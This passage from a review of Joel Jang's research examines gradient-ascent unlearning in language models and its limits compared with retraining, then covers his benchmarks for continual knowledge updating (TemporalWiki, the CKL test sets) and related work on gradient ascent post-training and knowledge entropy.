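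Those figures may be less bad than they look. In Huang and colleagues' table, a model that had never seen the forgotten authors still scored 0.408, presumably because answers to similar questions share much of their wording. They used a larger model, so the comparison is rough, but an overlap of 0.41 does not by itself show that the private details returned. On MUSE's news articles, the same kind of retraining produced an average overlap of only 0.053. The compression results are stronger evidence because Qian and colleagues counted correct answers, as judged by a language model, rather than shared words.

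Neither team tested the kind of passage Jang and colleagues used. Qian and colleagues say their study does not cover memorized private text, and a 200-token passage may be harder to restore than a one-word fact. No result here shows how much of the publisher's page would return if someone compressed the unlearned GPT-Neo.

Whether suppression is enough also depends on what access an attacker has to the model. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that GA leaves a model's internal representations largely intact. They accept that suppression is normally enough to stop someone who can only send prompts from extracting copyrighted text word for word. They call for more than suppression for memorized personal data, because an attacker may be able to train the model further. This is possible with GPT-Neo, since anyone can download its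 parameters.

### Matching a retrained model

Most of the later literature uses a stricter definition of forgetting than Jang's, in which an unlearned model should behave like a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the deleted part. Jang's forgetting threshold requires only that the model's scores on the deleted text be no higher than its average scores on unseen text.

Jang's threshold can be stricter or looser than a comparison with a retrained model. If a developer deletes one copy of a common software license and retrains, the new model will still reproduce the license because thousands of other copies remain, so it would fail Jang's threshold. A rare passage full of odd names, however, might score far below the average for unseen text even in a retrained model, so a model could meet the threshold while still retaining some memorization of the passage.

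Nearly all methods fail the stricter standard. None of the 14 methods Yin and colleagues tested on TOFU reached the 0.05 pass mark, and the best scored about 0.001. Shankar and colleagues found no method in their survey that achieves equivalence to retraining.

Matching a retrained model's loss is also not enough to reproduce its behavior. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several gradient-based methods to make small image classifiers forget one class of handwritten digit. They matched each model's loss on the forgotten digits to that of a retrained model. The models still made very different predictions from one another and from the retrained one.

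A model that consists of a single number shows why gradient ascent has trouble here. Minimizing squared error sets the number to the average of the training data, so if the data are nine 0s and one 10, the number is 1. Retraining without the 10 gives 0. Gradient ascent on the 10 moves the number from 1 down through 0 and on toward minus infinity, and nothing in the procedure indicates that 0 is the right place to stop. Retraining gives the deleted data a weight of zero in the objective, while ascent gives them a negative weight.

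Suppose instead that the data had been just −8 and 10. The average is again 1, but retraining without the 10 gives −8. Anyone who has only the model and the deleted item sees 1 and 10 in both cases, so they cannot tell whether to stop at 0 or at −8.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity for unlearning methods that have access only to the trained model and the data to forget. If two training sets produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion would produce very different models, no such method can closely match retraining in both cases. They show that this happens with several standard learning algorithms, including medians and a common type of linear classifier.

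The solution is for the model to store more about its training data than its ordinary task requires, which is the "memorization" in the title. One example is a learner that only has to find the point on a line where the labels change from 0 to 1. If storing that point takes 10 bits, preparing for near-exact deletion of up to 100 examples can take about 1,000 bits, because each deletion may expose a different next point.

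Jang's method fits the theorem's setting exactly, since it uses no retain data. The passages it is meant to forget are heavily memorized, but the condition for success that Radić and colleagues give concerns memorization of the rest of the training data. A developer who already has the text of a license learns nothing new from the model's ability to recite it. The developer needs to know how the model would treat the license if this copy had never been in the training data, and that depends on how many other copies remain.

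This does not prove that Jang's method must fail. The theorem covers guarantees that hold for every possible training set and every request, and its worked examples are far simpler than a language model. A large model stores a great deal about its training data, possibly enough to meet such a guarantee. Radić and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extract that information in a usable form, and gradient ascent does not extract it. They also note that Jang's method and its successors are designed for weaker, measurable kinds of forgetting, which may require much less stored information.

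According to Zhao and colleagues, Ioannis Mavrothalassitis and coauthors attribute the failures of gradient ascent in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) to statistical dependence between the data a model should forget and the data it should keep. Much of Jang's target text seems likely to have this problem, because licenses, court notices and patents share most of their wording with other documents of the same type, which the model should still be able to predict. A random string of digits depends on almost no other text, so it should be easier to forget.

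Jang and colleagues wanted to stop people from extracting particular passages, and they never claimed to match a retrained model. Extraction may be the main concern for someone whose phone number keeps appearing in a chatbot's answers. Retraining does not fully protect privacy either. If the image-model research that Jang and colleagues cite carries over to language models, removing one person's data can make other people's easier to expose, even when the removal is exact. But a developer who has to show that a person's data no longer affects the model can't use the forgetting threshold to do so.

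## Jang's work on adding and updating knowledge

Before the unlearning paper, Jang worked on how to teach a language model new facts without making it forget old ones. A developer can update a model by training it further on recent text. But this training changes parameters that also store older knowledge, and it does little to preserve facts that the recent text doesn't mention. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and preventing it is a central problem of continual learning.

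Forgetting is therefore a failure in this work, whereas it is the goal of unlearning. In the unlearning paper, Jang and colleagues write that some researchers treat memorization as a threat to privacy, while others treat it as useful because a model that stores facts can answer questions. They cite two of Jang's earlier papers as examples of the second view.

### Facts to keep, update and add

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) divided world knowledge into facts a model should keep, update or add. Barack Obama's birthplace is a fact to keep. Cristiano Ronaldo's club needed updating in 2021, when he moved from Juventus to Manchester United. A model whose training text ended in 2019 would need to add the winner of the 2020 US election.

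They tested T5, a Google model with 737 million parameters, already trained on web pages up to April 2019 and Wikipedia up to May 2020. They trained it further on 221,779 news articles from the following year, going over them four times. Each test question is a sentence with a blank, and the model's answer has to match the correct one exactly.

| Test set | Purpose | Questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
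| InvariantLAMA | Facts to keep | 17,474 | The maker of the iPod Touch (Apple) |
| UpdatedLAMA | Facts to update | 924 | The British prime minister (Theresa May, then Boris Johnson) |
| NewLAMA | Facts to add | 797 | The owner of the rights to a new television series (Disney) |
| NewLAMA-Easy | Facts to add, in wording closer to the articles | 11,177 | The university that two volleyball players chose (Howard) |

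The researchers drew the facts to keep from 28 types of relation that do not change, such as a person's birthplace. For UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, software generated questions from the news articles, crowd workers picked from them, and hired annotators searched the old web text for an earlier answer. Questions with a different earlier answer went into UpdatedLAMA, and those with no earlier answer went into NewLAMA.

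The sorting was imperfect. The paper's examples of NewLAMA questions include who founded bitcoin and who hosts Ellen DeGeneres's show, though neither fact was new in 2020. In an UpdatedLAMA example about the governor of New York, the outdated answer is Martin Van Buren, who held the office in 1829.

### What the updating methods achieved

Jang and his coauthors compared plain further training with several ways of reducing how much the model forgets. RecAdam adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their original values. Mix-Review mixes in some of the original training text, an approach known as rehearsal. LoRA, K-Adapter and Modular freeze the encoder, the part of T5 that reads the input, and add new parameters to train. These are small matrices in LoRA, extra layers in K-Adapter and a second, smaller encoder in Modular.

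| Method | Keep (%) | Update (%) | Add (%) | Ratio (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 24.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | – |
| Plain further training | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 13.2 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 13.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.6 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter, two added layers | 19.6 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Modular | 20.3 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 0.28 |

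The last column is the researchers' own measure of the trade-off, which they call FUAR. For a single round of updating, it is

FUAR = max(0, loss on facts to keep) / [max(0, gain on facts to update) + max(0, gain on facts to add)]

With plain further training, the model lost 11.28 percentage points on the facts to keep and gained 8.55 on the facts to update and 1.89 on the facts to add. The ratio of loss to total gain is 11.28 / (8.55 + 1.89), or 1.08. A ratio of 0 means the model lost nothing. If the model gained nothing on the facts to update or add, the ratio is undefined, and the researchers count this as the worst result.

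Adding parameters worked best. With plain further training, T5 lost nearly half its score on the facts it was meant to retain. With Modular, it lost about a sixth and also learned more. But no method did well on new facts. With K-Adapter, the best of them, T5 answered about 40 of the 797 NewLAMA questions correctly, compared with 15 before further training.

Jang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the number of old facts a model forgets for each one it learns, but this is too literal because the test sets have very different sizes. After plain further training, the model answered about 1,970 fewer questions correctly on the facts it was meant to keep and about 94 more on the other two sets. The ratio is more useful for comparing methods, although a method that learns very little can score misleadingly well, since a model that forgets nothing and learns a single fact gets a perfect score.

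Updating a model in several rounds made it forget more. The researchers took a tenth of the articles and trained T5 either on all of them at once or on the earlier ones and then the later ones, with the same total number of steps. With plain training, the model's score on facts it was meant to keep fell to 11.9% in one round and 9.4% in two, while with K-Adapter it fell to 18.2% and 15.8%. The methods that add parameters also have to add more in each round.

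In the unlearning experiments, by contrast, splitting the work into rounds reduced the damage. Neither paper compares these two results, and the tasks differ too much for one result to explain the other. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another. Whether the models retained a fact depended on how the researchers trained them on later facts.

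T5 may have kept some of the knowledge it seemed to lose. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other knowledge tasks, the T5 updated by ordinary continued training scored 24.9% on one question-answering test, close to the original model's 25.6%. They suggest that fine-tuning may have restored old knowledge, although some answers may have appeared in the fine-tuning data. Such a recovery would resemble the later finding that unlearned text can return after further training.

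### Training only on what changed

A test based on one year's news soon goes out of date, so Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed *TemporalWiki*, a benchmark that software can update every month without human labelling.

The software compares two consecutive monthly snapshots of English Wikipedia. It keeps new articles whole but only the new or changed sentences from existing articles. This leaves about 350 million tokens of training text out of 4.6 billion.

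The test questions come from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). The software compares snapshots from the same two months and sorts the facts into changed and unchanged. It keeps a fact only if the subject's Wikipedia article mentions the object. For a changed fact, that article must also be in the new training text. After further filtering, the first pair of months yielded 1,776 changed facts and 6,935 unchanged ones.

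Jang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, on the August 2021 snapshot and then updated it monthly until December. They measured its perplexity on the test facts after each update. Averaged over the four months, the results for the main methods were:

| Update | Time per update | Perplexity, unchanged facts | Perplexity, changed facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
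| None | – | 363 | 413 |
| Whole snapshot | 24 hours | 372 | 404 |
| Changes only | 2.5 hours | 419 | 338 |
| Changes only, with Mix-Review | 6 hours | 355 | 337 |
| Changes only, with K-Adapter | 2 hours | 331 | 336 |

Training only on the changes taught the model far more about the changed facts than training on the whole snapshot did. More than 90% of a snapshot is text the model has already seen, which seems to keep it from learning much from the rest. But plain training on the changes also made the model worse on unchanged facts. In one of the four months, it got so much worse on them that it did worse overall than the model trained on the whole snapshot.

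K-Adapter avoided this loss and took two hours per update, which is the basis for the paper's main figure of 12 times less computation. Plain training on the changes reduced computation by a factor of slightly less than ten.

The perplexities are very high because each test sentence is just a subject, relation and object strung together. The improvement from 413 to 336 is modest. It means that the model gives each token of a changed fact roughly a quarter more probability, which may not be enough to change its answer to a question.

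Mix-Review, which had come last with T5, did well here, and later researchers have also found rehearsal effective. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of old text substantially reduces forgetting. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), Ibrahim and coauthors kept the loss close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters by mixing in some old text and raising the learning rate again at the start of each update. The poor result with T5 was probably due more to that experiment's settings than to rehearsal.

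Researchers have continued to build on the Wikipedia method. *TiC-LM* (2025) includes an expanded version of the test, and *When to Review* (2026) describes training text made from differences between snapshots.

The method collects what Wikipedia editors add or change but ignores what they delete. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that a model that keeps up with the world also needs to lose misinformation and bias. They suggest using Wikipedia's deleted text to do this. The idea is close to unlearning, but the paper does not cite Jang's work on that subject.

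### Gradient ascent as a way to improve a model

The unlearning paper reported unexpected gains on Lambada. In *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*, Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2023) tried to turn this side effect into a method. They call their work a "direct extension" of the earlier finding.

They used OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each run applied up to 15 steps of gradient ascent to a single 200-token text. They made 300 runs per model, using 100 texts each from the extraction contest, ordinary web pages and GitHub. OPT had not trained on the GitHub code, so it was the least familiar material.

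The learning rate was the same as in the unlearning experiments, but the rule for stopping was different. Yoon and colleagues used no forgetting threshold and reported the step with the best validation score. The median results were:

| Model | Dialogue F1, before | Dialogue F1, after | Classification accuracy, before | Classification accuracy, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 11.8 | 12.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
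| 1.3B | 13.0 | 13.6 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 2.7B | 13.5 | 14.1 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| 6.7B, for comparison | 14.5 | – | 54.4 | – |

The typical run gained about half a point on dialogue and almost nothing on classification. The abstract's claim that the models become comparable to others two to three times their size "across 12 different NLP tasks" is therefore too broad. GitHub code gave the highest median dialogue score at every model size.

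Choosing the best of 15 steps on the validation data inflates these medians, because some steps score well by chance. The best evidence for a real gain is that the selected checkpoints improved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on separate dialogue test data. Human judges also compared the 2.7B model's replies in 100 conversations and found them more coherent after the change in 43% of cases and less coherent in 17%. The changed model's replies were also more than a quarter longer, which may account for part of the higher word overlap.

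Yoon and colleagues left Lambada out of their eight classification tasks, so they did not check the gains that had prompted the study. No independent test of the method appears to have followed.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the gains. It describes a method that tries random changes to a trained model's parameters and combines the versions that do well. This method often outperformed standard training methods, partly because the models reasoned better and partly because they formatted their answers better. If many small changes can raise a score, a search over 300 texts and 15 steps could find improvements even if gradient ascent had no special benefit. This connection is only a conjecture, since the paper does not test gradient ascent.

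### Two later papers

In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang and coauthors adapted models to individual users by training a separate version for each preference and merging the parameters of the versions a user wants. The work concerns how a model responds rather than which facts it stores, and its only link to unlearning is that Jang worked on both.

Jang was also a coauthor of a study of why models absorb new facts less well late in their original training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, examined the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge. Each of these layers produces a weighted sum of stored vectors:

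output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The weights c depend on the input. To calculate knowledge entropy, the researchers average the absolute size of each weight over many tokens and divide it by the total for the layer, which gives a share pᵢ for each vector. The entropy of a layer is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. With four vectors in equal use, H is 1.39. If one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is only 0.17.

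Kim and colleagues measured knowledge entropy in OLMo, a family of open models with checkpoints released from throughout training. It fell steadily in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions. They then trained different checkpoints further on medical abstracts mixed with paragraphs about fictional people and things. The 1-billion-parameter model's predictions of the fictional facts improved by 25.2% when this training started from an early checkpoint and by 18.8% when it started from the last one. Its average score on six ordinary tasks fell by 10.5% from the early checkpoint and by 19.5% from the last.

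Their explanation is that training changes a vector in proportion to its weight, so when a few vectors carry more of the weight, new facts repeatedly overwrite those vectors and leave the rest largely unused. Knowledge entropy correlates strongly with both learning (0.94) and forgetting (−0.96), but so would almost anything else that changes steadily during training. In a better test, they amplified the least active half of the vectors in the final model. This generally improved both learning and retention, though not to the level of a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy.

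When Kim and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, the last checkpoint learned the fictional facts slightly better than the early one (22.6% against 21.6%), although it still forgot more. The decline in learning may therefore come partly from applying large updates to a model that had finished training with very small ones.

The experiments follow the approach of Jang's 2021 paper on continual learning, but Kim and colleagues do not cite the unlearning paper. Their results raise the possibility that gradient ascent, like other further training, damages a model more at the end of its original training than halfway through. Testing this would require running the same unlearning task on several checkpoints of one model.
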